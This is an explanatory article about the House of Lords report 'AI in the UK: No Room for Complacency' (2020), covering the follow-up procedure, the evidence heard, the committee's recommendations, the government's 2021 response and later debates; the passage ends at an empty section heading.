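# AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency (2020) and parliamentary follow-up inquiries on AI policy

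## The 2018 report and why the Lords created a follow-up procedure (2017 to 2019)

*AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* is a report by the Liaison Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. The committee took evidence in October 2020 and published the report on 18 December. It examines what the government had done about *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. That select committee no longer existed, so the Liaison Committee used, for the first time, a procedure the House had agreed to in October 2019 for following up the work of dissolved committees.

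### What a Lords committee can do

A select committee is a small group of members whom the House appoints to investigate a subject. It invites written evidence, questions witnesses and publishes a report with recommendations, most of them aimed at ministers. By convention the government replies in writing, normally within two months. The House then holds a take-note debate, in which peers discuss the report and a minister speaks for the government, but the debate does not bind ministers to act. UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) shows that the response to the 2018 AI report arrived on 28 June and that the House began scheduling a debate only after that.

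A committee cannot make the government act, and the government does not always meet its duty to reply promptly. Lord Lang of Monkton, who had chaired the Lords Constitution Committee, described such delays in a 2019 debate recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official record, as *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)*. The government had taken about a year to answer one of that committee's two reports on devolution and intergovernmental relations, and two years to answer the other. Lang called the replies generally "bland and complacent". A Treasury minister had also twice declined to give evidence to the Economic Affairs Committee, although relations later improved.

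Committees have to rely on persuasion, which can work slowly. The House of Lords' own summary of its committees' work in 2018–19 gives an example. In 2017 a Lords sub-committee called for a body to hold the government to account on environmental law after Brexit. The government dismissed the idea, then published plans for one in December 2018. Other causes may well have mattered more than the report. Still, the case suggests that the government's response is an unreliable measure of a report's effect, because ministers may later adopt a recommendation they rejected in the first months or fail to act on one they welcomed.

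Part of the weakness is constitutional. In *Reviewing the review*, a study of Lords committees, Connolly, Flinders and Judge (2021) point out that it is awkward for unelected peers to scrutinise elected ministers. Lords committees traditionally dealt with this by focusing on detail and avoiding controversy. Their authority rests on their members' expertise and on a less partisan style than that of Commons committees.

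Some House of Lords committees are permanent, but special inquiry committees study one subject and then disband. They typically have 12 members and last about ten months, according to Randalls Monitoring's *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025). They were called "ad hoc committees" until 2019, when Lord McFall of Alcluith introduced the new name to the House (Hansard, 2019). McFall chaired the Liaison Committee, the permanent body that oversees the other Lords committees, divides resources among them and recommends subjects for special inquiries. Its members include the leaders of the three main parties in the Lords or their representatives, according to the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. The Commons has its own Liaison Committee.

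### The 2018 inquiry and its recommendations

The House set up the AI Committee on 29 June 2017 to examine the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, chaired the thirteen-member committee. It received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind, met researchers and start-ups in Cambridge, and took a lesson in programming a neural network. The committee published its report on 16 April 2018.

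The committee set aside superintelligent machines and judged that the real risks and opportunities of AI were "far more mundane", so its advice was practical and mostly about institutions. The report ended with 74 numbered items. Clement-Jones described them all as recommendations, but many are observations, and nobody can check whether a government has carried those out. In the first item, for instance, the committee notes that media coverage of AI can be sensationalist and that the government should not interfere with it. Other items had deadlines: a global summit in London by the end of 2019 and a framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018.

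Six strands of the advice matter most here, because the Liaison Committee returned to them in 2020.

**An AI code.** Companies were already writing their own ethical principles, and the committee thought the effort lacked coordination. It recommended a single code for public and private organisations. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a new government advisory body, would draw it up with help from the AI Council, a planned group of outside experts, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national research centre for AI. The committee offered five principles as a starting point:

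1. AI should serve the common good.
2. It should be intelligible and fair.
3. It should not weaken people's data rights or privacy.
4. All citizens should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside it.
5. Nobody should give it autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

The code would be voluntary at first, perhaps with the CDEI overseeing those who signed up, and might later form the basis for law. Witnesses disagreed about whether a voluntary code could work. The investor Eileen Burbidge expected companies with visible ethics boards to win more customers. The technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch thought only law would work, since nobody agreed on what was acceptable. When the committee asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how the company made sure its staff followed its principles, he struggled to answer. The committee favoured the voluntary approach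 but conceded that such principles could turn into box-ticking.

The committee thought "blanket AI-specific regulation" inappropriate at that stage and preferred to leave each sector to its existing regulator. The Office for AI, the government unit that coordinated AI policy, would work with the CDEI to identify gaps in regulation. The committee recognised that this could add a lot to regulators' work, especially for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and wanted the National Audit Office's advice on whether they had the money for it.

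In a data trust, an independent steward manages data on behalf of those who share it. The government had already taken up the idea from the Hall-Pesenti Review, a 2017 study of the British AI industry. The committee objected that people whose personal data went into a trust would have no say in its decisions. It asked for regular consultation, personal data representatives or some other way to give them a say.

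The government had announced several AI bodies in quick succession, and the committee feared they would overlap. It wanted the Office for AI to coordinate them and write a national policy framework. Under its plan, the bodies would agree their work programmes with one another every quarter, and it would be clear which Cabinet minister was responsible.

The committee expected AI to put both blue- and white-collar jobs at risk. It supported the government's National Retraining Scheme and asked industry to match the scheme's public funding.

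The UK counted a military system as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A weapon that chose its own targets by a simple rule would arguably not qualify. The Lords committee found the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and thought it limited Britain's part in international talks. It recommended that a panel of military and AI experts agree new wording within eight months.

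The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also asked for an annual report to Parliament on progress against its recommendations, and saw a clear role in this for the Office for AI. But this meant the government would be reporting on its own progress, and the committee would no longer exist to review the reports.

### The government's answer and the debate of November 2018

The government's response appeared on 28 June 2018, a little over ten weeks after the report. In their covering letter, the ministers Gyimah and James (2018) called the report "timely" and "well-informed". Computer Weekly's *Government welcomes Lords AI report, vaunts industrial strategy* (2018) described the response as supportive. So did WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018), which noted that ministers had used it to point to the CDEI, the Office for AI and the AI Council.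 Agreement in that form was easy to give, because two of the three bodies were still taking shape and nobody could know in June 2018 whether they would do what the committee wanted.

The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, seven months after publication. Clement-Jones opened the debate by giving the government a "mixed scorecard" (Hansard, 2018). He credited ministers with accepting the need for an ethical approach, committing to retraining, appointing a chair for the CDEI and opening a consultation on its role, including the governance of data trusts. The centre was also starting two studies, one on bias and one on microtargeting.

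Clement-Jones saw the government's AI sector deal with industry as only a start towards a national framework. He asked when the AI Council would be operating and whether the CDEI would have enough resources. The Department of Health had accepted the need for transparency only with qualifications, and the Department for Education was "defensive" about apprenticeships and skills shortages. He was most worried by the Ministry of Defence, which had kept its distinction between automated and autonomous weapons. He said that no other country shared this distinction and that Britain appeared to be developing autonomous drones.

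Most of the credit was for intentions and first steps, such as an appointment, a consultation or a commitment. Someone would have to ask again in a year or two to find out what came of them. Another speech that day showed how quickly things could change. Lord Hollick, who had sat on the committee, recalled its visit to DeepMind, where members heard that Google, its owner, had undertaken to keep DeepMind's health business within DeepMind and in London. Google had just absorbed that business. Because the committee no longer existed, it could not call the company back to explain, and Hollick could only put a question to the minister.

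### The gap and the remedy

A permanent committee can follow up its own reports. In January 2020, for example, the Economic Affairs Committee took fresh evidence on its reports on the High Speed 2 railway and on housebuilding, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Review of House of Lords investigative and scrutiny committee activity in 2019–20* (2020). A special inquiry committee cannot do this, and because the House was appointing four of them a year, a growing number of recommendations had no committee to follow them up.

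In practice, follow-up was left to former chairs, if they chose to do it. Baroness Tyler of Enfield, who had chaired a committee on financial exclusion, spent the next 18 months pressing the government to take the committee's report seriously. She had some success, but felt keenly that she was working "with no status or backing from the House". Lord Lipsey, who had chaired a committee on opinion polling, said that once the committee ended, the clerks left and the press work tailed off. He thought it a "terrible waste" to spend so much on a good report and then very little on "making it stick".

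The remedy came out of a much wider exercise. In January 2018 the Liaison Committee had begun what Scottish Legal News' *Lords Liaison Committee launches review of committees* described as the first full review of the Lords' investigative committees in 25 years. Brexit was one reason for it, because a large part of the committee system dealt with the European Union. The result was the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Review of House of Lords Investigative and Scrutiny Committees* (2019), published on 17 July 2019 as HL Paper 398. Its main proposals were to organise committees by theme and to create a new one on public services. The follow-up procedure was a smaller item. McFall's speech of 3 October 2019 and UK Parliament's *New Select Committee on Public Services proposed*, a notice from July, give the steps:

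1. At a convenient point after publication, the chair of the former committee asks the Liaison Committee for a follow-up inquiry.
2. The Liaison Committee decides whether to accept the case.
3. If it does, it co-opts the former chair and three other former members.
4. The enlarged committee holds two or three evidence sessions.
5. It publishes a short report, and the government must respond in the usual way.

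These rules leave a lot to judgement. Follow-up is not automatic, because a former chair who has lost interest or left the House could end the matter at the first step. McFall set no fixed interval and no test for deciding which cases deserve an inquiry. The Liaison Committee had eleven members in July 2020, so four former members of the original committee would bring knowledge of the subject but remain a minority among people who had not written the report. That seems a sensible mix, since people are not the most detached judges of whether their own advice was worth taking. The last step, though, only produces another government response, with all the weaknesses of the first.

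McFall argued that the change would bring "added rigour" and let former members examine the effect of their recommendations on policy. McFall also told the House that each inquiry notionally cost £225,000 and that the Lords needed to see value for that money.

Nobody in the debate opposed the procedure, but some speakers doubted that it went far enough. Lipsey welcomed further hearings but also wanted chairs to lobby ministers and officials directly, and committees to reissue their reports whenever the subject was in the news. Lipsey thought debates in the chamber were nearly useless for this because committee members praised one another and newspapers took no notice. Lord Winston, who had chaired the Science and Technology Committee some twenty years earlier, said the value of its reports on cannabis and antibiotic resistance was only now becoming visible, "because the follow-up has been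 so poor". His example is awkward for the reform because his committee was permanent, which suggests that having a body able to follow up does not ensure that it will.

Lord Campbell-Savours objected to party whips sitting on the Liaison Committee, saying they had worked against his proposal for an inquiry into identity cards. His complaint was about how the committee chose new subjects, but the same people would now decide which old reports to reopen, including some embarrassing to a government. Resources were also short. McFall put the Lords' committee staff budget at about £4 million, against £16 million in the Commons.

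Connolly and colleagues later raised a broader version of these worries. They thought the review's ambitions for holding government to account did not match the political setting in which Lords committees work, and they listed ministerial defensiveness among the likely difficulties. The House agreed to the review's recommendations in full on the day of the debate.

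## How the 2020 inquiry was run and what it found

The Liaison Committee's first follow-up began on 27 February 2020, when McFall, as Senior Deputy Speaker of the Lords, wrote to the minister for universities and science. The reply came more than six months later, on 16 September, according to UK Parliament's official record of the inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence Committee*. The pandemic probably accounts for much of the delay. The law firm CMS noted in an early 2021 commentary that the committee had previously followed up on old reports by writing to ministers. If it had relied on that method alone, it would have had only the information the government chose to provide, and would have waited until the autumn to get it.

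The new procedure let the committee question people too, and it did all its questioning on one morning, 14 October, by video link. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), a public notice of the meeting, listed seven possible questions in advance. The three panels, as set out in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions Document* (2020), were these:

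| Start | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 9.30 | Present and predicted impact of AI | Dame Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, computer scientists; Daniel Susskind, economist |
| 10.15 | Ethics, governance and regulation | Simon McDougall, deputy information commissioner; Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI; Roger Taylor, chair of the CDEI |
| 11.00 | Government AI policy | Amanda Solloway, science minister; Caroline Dinenage, digital minister; Lorna Gratton, co-head of the Office for AI |

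Seven members of the Liaison Committee attended. Clement-Jones joined them with four other former members of the AI committee: Lord Hollick, Lord St John of Bletso, Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford. That was one more than the 2019 review had provided for. McFall introduced each panel, but the five former members asked all the questions. The other six members of the Liaison Committee do not speak in any of the three transcripts.

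### The experts and the regulators

Clement-Jones opened by repeating a question the AI committee had asked in 2017, about the biggest opportunities and risks of AI over the next five years. Hall and Wooldridge had both given evidence to the earlier inquiry, so members could compare their new answers with their old ones. In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Wooldridge stood by his predictions that healthcare was the best opportunity and misuse of personal data the main risk. He had also reread his earlier evidence and found that he and Hall had both called for more trained people. New doctoral centres and other schemes were now supplying some. Repeating a question to the same witnesses takes little effort and gives a committee a baseline that a new witness cannot offer, although here the witnesses were assessing their own forecasts.

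The other risk Wooldridge raised was complacency, where people trust a machine too much. A system for diagnosing cancer may seem to work so well that doctors stop checking it, although the technology is "really brittle". He had the same worry about a system in Durham for judging whether the police should hold people in custody overnight. The committee later put the word "complacency" in the title of its report, but it was mainly warning ministers about coordination.

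The sharpest disagreement was over jobs. Susskind thought the pandemic had made automation more of a threat. He said firms tend to automate in recessions, and that about 88% of the losses of middle-skilled jobs in the United States had come within a year of a recession. The pandemic gave employers another reason to automate, he argued, because machines do not fall ill or have to self-isolate. He expected employers to feel that incentive once the government ended its wage subsidies, which had supported up to 9.4 million workers at a time. He worried most about low-paid work involving personal contact or manual skill, which was hard to automate but had been hit by the virus.

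Hall was "not as pessimistic" as Susskind, because firms would have less money to invest, some were not yet digital, and earlier forecasts had predicted job losses too soon. Wooldridge's view was closer to Hall's. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 2016 that hospitals might as well stop training radiologists, but Wooldridge did not think any radiologist had lost a job to AI since. He was more pessimistic about call centres. Susskind and Hall disagreed less than it seems, because Susskind was describing firms' incentive to automate and Hall was describing whether they had the means. Nobody on the panel gave a figure for British jobs lost to AI so far.

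At the end of the session, Clement-Jones asked for one-word answers on whether Britain was still as internationally competitive as it had been at the time of the first inquiry. Susskind and Wooldridge said no, and Hall said yes. Clement-Jones promised to "unpack that at a future date".

Kind gave the House of Lords Liaison Committee the strongest criticism of the voluntary approach. She counted about 100 ethical codes and guidelines published since 2017. She said people now broadly agreed on principles, but self-regulation and companies' internal ethics processes had not secured accountability or public trust. In her institute's research, members of the public repeatedly said they would trust a technology only if it had external oversight. Kind wanted some check on systems before their release, because developers were beta testing them on the public, but she did not want to rush into legislation.

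McDougall was more content with the existing rules. Most difficult uses of AI involved personal data, so data protection law already applied, and he did not ask for a wider remit. He expected many of the worst failures to come from neglecting basic steps, as they do in cybersecurity. Taylor thought social media needed new law, but more often found that organisations did not know how to apply existing law. For example, there are several ways to measure bias, and an algorithm will always fail one of them, so an organisation has to choose a measure and defend its choice.

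### The ministers

Because ministers appeared last, members could ask them about the morning's evidence. This worked best on local government. Kind had said that councils lacked the support to put central government's AI principles into practice. When Rock raised this with the ministers, Gratton, who had heard Kind's evidence, found it "slightly disappointing" and said officials needed to make sure the guidance reached councils.

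Other answers were less detailed. Clement-Jones asked whether any uses of AI were early candidates for regulation, given that the CDEI had published a survey of risks in five sectors that June. Gratton had no specific thoughts. She told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that it "remains to be seen" whether departments would comply with the government's own guidelines on data ethics and on buying AI. Dinenage thought existing legal instruments were enough for now.

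The 2018 committee had asked for clear ministerial responsibility. Two and a half years later, Solloway, one of the responsible ministers, told the 2020 inquiry that she had had a grid drawn up because she "was not quite sure where everything sat cross-departmentally". The Office for AI, shared between two departments, held the policy expertise. The Government Digital Service and the Cabinet Office handled both the use of AI across government and the government's use of data. She said there were other responsibilities too, and offered to send the committee the grid.

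Dinenage agreed that the document looked complicated, but called the spread of responsibility "a strength". If one minister were responsible for AI, she argued, other departments "may slightly disengage". She had seen this as a health minister, when her department first wrote a strategy for carers that left out schools and the welfare system. Officials from across government then reworked it, and seven ministers signed it. Clement-Jones called this the most sophisticated argument against a single AI minister he had heard. The argument is fair, but her example also supports the committee's complaint that nobody senior enough was bringing departments together on AI, because the carers strategy improved when somebody did that.

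### The findings on living with AI

McFall closed the hearing by saying that Clement-Jones and the other former members would draft a report for the Liaison Committee to agree and publish. Two of the AI committee's former staff helped, Clement-Jones told peers in a later debate (Hansard, 2022). The report came out on 18 December, nine weeks after the hearing. It has 17 numbered conclusions and recommendations under eight headings. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reprints them all.

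Under "Public understanding and data", the committee returned to two requests from 2018, including one for industry, guided by the AI Council, to find voluntary ways to tell people when AI was making significant decisions about them. The government did not announce the council's members until May 2019, and the committee could not see why it had taken so long. In a 2020 government survey, only 28% of people felt positive about AI, and 44% felt neither positive nor negative. The committee now wanted the government itself to actively explain how AI used people's data.

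The other request concerned data trusts. Dinenage said the government had run pilots and was happy for the Open Data Institute, a non-profit body, to take the work on. The committee replied that progress "must pick up pace", and asked for data trusts "as envisaged in the Hall-Pesenti Review". This is odd, because the AI committee had criticised that model in 2018 for leaving out the people whose data it used, a criticism that does not appear in any of the 17 items.

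On ethics, the AI committee had asked the CDEI in 2018 for a single AI code, "with a degree of urgency". By 2020 the CDEI existed, but there was no such code. Companies and professional bodies had written many of their own. The Government Digital Service and the Office for AI had published guidance with the Turing Institute, but only for the public sector, and the committee judged it "not a foundation for a countrywide ethical framework". It also thought that self-regulation alone would produce inconsistent codes that nobody could enforce.

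The witnesses Hall, Susskind, Kind and McDougall thought the work had shifted from agreeing ethical principles to applying them. Hall said that a promise to use AI for good was a fabulous statement but "quite meaningless" as a guide to what would happen. She wanted simple frameworks that companies could use to audit their algorithms and data. The committee agreed, and said the debate about what the ethics should be was largely over and the task was now "how to instil them".

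*AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* recommended that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) establish and publish national standards in two frameworks. One would cover the ethical development of AI, including prejudice and bias, and the other would cover its ethical use by policymakers and businesses. The split makes sense because a developer can test a system for bias but cannot control what a council later does with it. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, said that any such work should begin by mapping existing standards, and that the people affected would need proper consultation.

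The new recommendation was more practical than the old one but left some of the same gaps. It set no date and did not specify whether the standards would be voluntary, although Hollick had asked ministers whether an ethical framework should have a statutory basis. It also gave the work to the CDEI, which had not produced the first code. The CDEI's chair, Taylor, had given evidence to the committee for a whole session, but nobody had asked him what had happened to that code. Clement-Jones later told the House that the follow-up had urged a statutory footing for the CDEI, but that request is not among the 17 items either.

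On "Jobs", the 2018 committee had backed the National Retraining Scheme. Since then, the government had funded 2,500 places on courses for graduates converting to AI and data science, and the pandemic had disrupted the labour market. The 2020 committee's witnesses disagreed, and it found "no clear sense of the impact AI will have on jobs". It asked the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk and the skills they lacked, and called for a training scheme to help people work alongside AI.

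UK Parliament's press notice, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), was less careful. It lists as a finding that AI "will not necessarily make huge numbers of people redundant". Those are Wooldridge's words from the hearing, but the notice leaves out that he went on to say "but it will make people redundant".

The fourth heading, "Public trust and regulation", covers the 2018 advice to avoid blanket AI law and have the Office for AI and the CDEI look for gaps in regulation. Since then, the CDEI had surveyed risks in five sectors and the ICO had issued practical guidance. The Liaison Committee again preferred sector regulators, and now considered them better placed to find the gaps. It asked the ICO to develop a training course for their staff by July 2021, and the Office for AI to monitor how many took it. This is the only one of the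 17 items with a calendar deadline, which makes it the easiest to check. The new recommendations do not address whether regulators could afford the extra work, a question the 2018 committee had raised.

### The findings on government and Britain's position

On "The role of Government", the committee praised ministers for setting up a considered range of advisory bodies. The 2018 plan had left the Office for AI to coordinate them. Taylor said the bodies now talked to one another regularly, but the committee decided that this was not enough and that coordination "must start at the top". It asked for a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy and the use of data in national and local government. The Cabinet committee's first job would be to commission a five-year AI strategy and consider whether the existing bodies were the right ones. This proposal partly addresses Dinenage's point, because a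 Cabinet committee can involve every department without handing AI to any one of them.

The 2018 committee had examined how government adopted and bought AI. In 2020, its successors recommended that the government immediately appoint a "Chief Data Officer" to champion AI in the public service and make sure that officials used public data safely. The recommendation came from the government's own promise. According to CMS, the government had listed the appointment in 2017 among its priorities for the period to 2020 but had taken no steps to recruit anyone.

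The section headed "Autonomy Development Centre" concerns the definition of autonomous weapons, which the Ministry of Defence had declined to change after the 2018 report. On 19 November 2020 the prime minister announced a military AI centre. The Liaison Committee warned that the mismatch between the UK's definition and those of other countries would hold back the centre's work, and said that fixing this should be the centre's first priority. The announcement came five weeks after the hearing, where nobody had raised autonomous weapons and no defence witness had appeared. That omission is hard to understand, given how much the ministry had worried Clement-Jones in 2018.

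Finally, under "The United Kingdom as a world leader", the committee considered the 2018 call for more visas for people with AI skills. Britain had since left the European Union and helped found the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international forum. Ministers pointed to an index that ranked the country third in AI, behind the United States and China, and to a points-based immigration system due in January. Wooldridge, who recruits researchers, said Britain's reputation as an open and stable society had "taken a bit of a battering". The committee concluded that the country remained attractive but that immigration rules must help rather than obstruct AI research. It did not settle whether Britain had become less competitive.

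### Weaknesses of the method and the case for it

CMS made the most specific criticism of the committee's reasoning. It could not tell what evidence supported the conclusion that the challenges of AI "cannot currently be tackled by cross-cutting regulation". The transcripts largely support this criticism. McDougall said existing law was broadly adequate, Kind said there was no need to hurry, and Gratton said sectors knew their own needs best. These are reasons to wait, but no witness argued that a general AI law could not work, and none was asked about it. The check before release that Kind proposed would itself apply across sectors. CMS also pointed out that the committee had not discussed the AI regulation proposals that the European Parliament adopted that October. By May 2022 Clement-Jones himself was telling peers that "some horizontality" was needed, meaning rules that apply across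 sectors.

The narrow evidence base made this kind of gap more likely. The follow-up had nine witnesses, compared with 57 in the first inquiry, and UK Parliament's record of it lists no written evidence apart from the exchange of letters. Nobody came from an AI company, a trade union or a local council, so Kind had to describe the councils' difficulties from her institute's research. A small inquiry can be enough to check progress, such as whether the government has appointed a Chief Data Officer, but it is a weaker basis for new policy, which several of the 17 items proposed.

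A single session also gave members little time to pursue a point. Kind argued that a few American companies controlled most of the data that AI development depends on, and that regulators should break up that control. The trade press treated this as the day's main news, with Computer Weekly running the headline *Public data should not be held by US tech giants*, but none of the recommendations addresses it.

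Former members of the AI committee asked all the questions and drafted the report on whether the government had followed advice they had given. People in that position tend to ask whether ministers followed the advice more often than whether it was good. The 2019 procedure allowed for this by keeping the former members in a minority, but the majority said nothing in public. The Liaison Committee could have changed the draft before agreeing to it, so its approval was, in principle, a safeguard.

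Several people also held posts in the bodies under discussion. Rock and the Bishop of Oxford sat on the board of the CDEI while questioning its chair, and the resulting report recommended that the CDEI write national standards. The bishop was also working on a project with the Ada Lovelace Institute. Hall chaired that institute, had co-written the review that proposed data trusts and was a member of the AI Council. When Rock asked for one thing the government should do, Hall called for a stronger Office for AI and added, "Please, government, listen to your AI Council." The report also recommended that the government make sure it listens to the council's advice.

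The House of Lords Liaison Committee published its members' interests in *Declarations of interest for the artificial intelligence follow-up inquiry* (2020) the day before the hearing, and members stated them again before their questions. Few people in Britain knew AI policy well in 2020, and most of them held posts of this kind, so a panel without such connections would have known less. Former members knew what each recommendation had meant and how ministers had first answered it. But disclosure does not make anyone more willing to ask whether the CDEI was the right body for the job, and the committee left that question to the proposed Cabinet committee.

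The other defence of the inquiry is that it was fast. Its members already knew the subject, and it published its report nine weeks after the hearing. But counted from McFall's letter in February, the process took almost ten months, which is about as long as a special inquiry committee normally exists.

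## What the government answered and what became of the recommendations (2021 to 2026)

The government replied on 22 February 2021, according to Parliament's page for the UK government's *Government response to AI in the UK* (2021). That was two months and four days after the report, far quicker than the replies Lang had complained about. Dinenage and Solloway, who had both given evidence in October, signed the covering letter. They addressed it to Clement-Jones as though the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had written the new report, and ended it with "We hope you are reassured by this response."

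### The reply of February 2021

The table lists a grade for each answer to the committee's nine main requests, along with the words from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport that justify the grade. "Deferred" means ministers promised to think about a request, and "sidestepped" means they answered with something else.

| Request | Answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A Cabinet committee on AI and data | Any future strategy "would include considerations of governance" | Deferred |
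| A five-year AI strategy | The AI Council had proposed a strategy, "which the Government is currently considering" | Deferred |
| A Chief Data Officer, immediately | Three other digital appointments; new governance structures "will be considered" | Sidestepped |
| National ethical standards from the CDEI | Ministers were "considering what the Centre for Data Ethics' future functions should be" | Deferred |
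| An ICO training course by July 2021 | Talks among regulators "may result in the ICO developing a training course" | Deferred |
| Faster work on data trusts | A project was working "towards a repeatable legal framework for data governance" | Partly accepted |
| A scheme to train people to work alongside AI | "the Government has invested in this area" | Sidestepped |
| A definition of autonomous weapons in line with other countries' | There was "no common standard against which to align" | Refused |
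| Immigration rules that help AI research | Attracting talent was "of paramount importance" | Accepted |

Ministers fully accepted only one recommendation, which required nothing new of them because the policy was already a year old. They wrote that on 27 January the government had announced a fast-track visa for scientists, which "will open on 20 February". Both dates were in 2020. The Global Talent visa opened a week before McFall sent the letter that began the follow-up, so it cannot have been a response to anything the committee said. Somebody had evidently pasted in an old announcement without changing the tense. The passage on skills has the same fault, describing a free online Skills Toolkit that the government launched "earlier this year" and is expanding "today", which was true in September 2020.

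The jobs forecast was out of date too. Ministers quoted the World Economic Forum's 2018 estimate that automation would displace 75 million jobs worldwide and create 133 million between 2018 and 2022. In October 2020 the Forum had published a new estimate of 85 million jobs displaced and 97 million created by 2025, which cut the net gain from 58 million to 12 million. Neither forecast is very informative about Britain, for which ministers cited an official estimate that about 7.5% of jobs were at high risk, and noted that it predated the pandemic.

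The government's answer on jobs also avoided the question by listing existing programmes: free college courses for adults, flexible loans, a £2.5 billion skills fund, a £3 million digital fund for Greater Manchester and Lancashire, £8 million of digital boot camps, AI apprenticeships and 2,500 university conversion courses. Some were probably useful, but the apprenticeships and conversion courses were for people who wanted to work in AI rather than alongside it, and most of the other programmes would have existed without AI. Ministers did not say whether the AI Council would identify the industries most at risk, as the committee had asked. Nor did they mention the National Retraining Scheme, which the government had since folded into the skills fund.

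They also left out the request that Britain challenge unethical uses of AI by other governments.

The government's answer on training was more substantial than its grade suggests. Ministers said that a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations would form a sub-group, chaired by the ICO, to look for gaps, consider training needs and discuss how to take the committee's recommendations forward. This is the clearest case in the reply of ministers arranging something because of the report, although the reply left out the July deadline.

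Ministers agreed with the committee's aim on weapons but declined its request. The UK had recently accepted NATO's definition of an autonomous system, replacing the "higher-level intent" test that the 2018 committee had criticised. But NATO's definition covers autonomous systems in general, and the UK now had "no operative definition" of autonomous weapons. Ministers said countries disagreed too much for the UK to align with a common definition, and attached a table of definitions as evidence. The table is weaker evidence than they suggested, because the United States, the Non-Aligned Movement and the International Committee of the Red Cross all describe a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Only the French definition is much narrower, since it requires that the military chain of command have no link to the weapon.

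### The debate of May 2022

Peers did not debate the report until 25 May 2022, 17 months after publication. Ten spoke, including four who had sat on the AI committee. They met in Grand Committee while the House debated the Procurement Bill in the main chamber. The timing was unfortunate because one of Clement-Jones's complaints was that nothing in the bill reflected the government's own guidelines on buying AI.

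Clement-Jones reviewed the government's record under five headings (Hansard, 2022). On trust and understanding, he said there had been too little progress on data trusts and called the government's plans to loosen data protection law "a backward step". On ethics and regulation, he praised the joint work of the main digital regulators but was still waiting for a promised White Paper. On coordination and strategy, he thought the aims of the new National AI Strategy "absolutely spot on", but saw no way of making central or local government comply with AI standards and called the Home Office "still a law unto itself". On jobs and skills, he doubted that the "pace, scale and ambition" of the government's efforts were enough. On Britain as a world leader, he worried about research visas and the failure to agree access to the EU's Horizon research fund.

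Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, spoke almost entirely about weapons. He thought the government's long comparison of definitions alone justified the word "complacency" in the report's title. He also drew on the Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software to prosecute more than 900 sub-postmasters. English courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Browne said the law should presume the opposite for lethal machines. He wanted an international treaty and pointed out that the 2018 committee had thought autonomous weapons deserved their own inquiry.

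Lord Evans of Weardale chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which had published its own report on AI in 2020. He was more encouraged by the government's direction and, like the Liaison Committee, preferred to leave AI to sector regulators. He criticised how the state buys AI. It buys a lot and could insist on systems whose decisions people can explain, but his committee had found no sign that it was doing so.

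Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay replied for the government. He promised the White Paper by the end of the year and a defence AI strategy that summer, with an updated position on autonomous weapons. He listed pilots of data trusts, 2,000 more scholarships for conversion courses and 1,000 more PhD places. He said the government was considering cross-sector principles, which brought it somewhat closer to Clement-Jones's position. He did not mention a Cabinet committee. Clement-Jones thanked him for an elegant reply but said "we want stronger meat in response on almost every occasion".

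Nobody in the debate mentioned the ICO's training course or the Chief Data Officer. This was a missed chance, because the minister could have given a yes or no answer on either.

### The national strategy and the problem of credit

The government published the National AI Strategy in September 2021, seven months after saying it was considering one. The strategy set out a ten-year plan to invest in AI, spread its use through the economy and get its governance right. It is the follow-up's biggest success if measured only by the number of requests met.

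But the government's own advisers had asked for the same thing. The AI Council (2021) published its AI Roadmap on 6 January, 19 days after the Lords report, with 16 recommendations to help the government write a national AI strategy. The roadmap drew on more than 100 outside experts, so work on it must have begun well before the Lords report came out.

Ministers seem to have mainly followed the Council. In their reply to the Lords, they credited the idea of a strategy to the Roadmap. The Lords had asked for a five-year strategy and the Council for investment over "a decade and beyond", and the government chose ten years. The covering letter to Clement-Jones also seems to confuse the committee's report with the Roadmap. It thanks the committee for "outlining the need to double down on ambitions", a phrase that appears in none of the committee's 17 items but is one of the Roadmap's two main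 messages.

The Lords may still have had an effect. Two bodies made the same request within three weeks, which was harder for ministers to put off than a request from one, and the follow-up obliged ministers to say publicly that they were considering a strategy. But the two bodies were not independent of each other, since Hall was a witness for one and a member of the other.

The same difficulty affects most of the other recommendations. Before crediting the report with a change, one would want to know that ministers had not already planned it, that nobody closer to them was asking for it, and that it came soon enough for the report to be a likely cause. Ministers had already planned the visa, and someone closer to them was asking for the strategy.

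The strategy did not last ten years as the main statement of policy. Labour won the 2024 election and in January 2025 published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for it. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when peers asked a minister in January 2026 how well prepared Britain was for AI, the minister began with the Action Plan's measures on computing power, start-ups and skills.

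### Who is in charge

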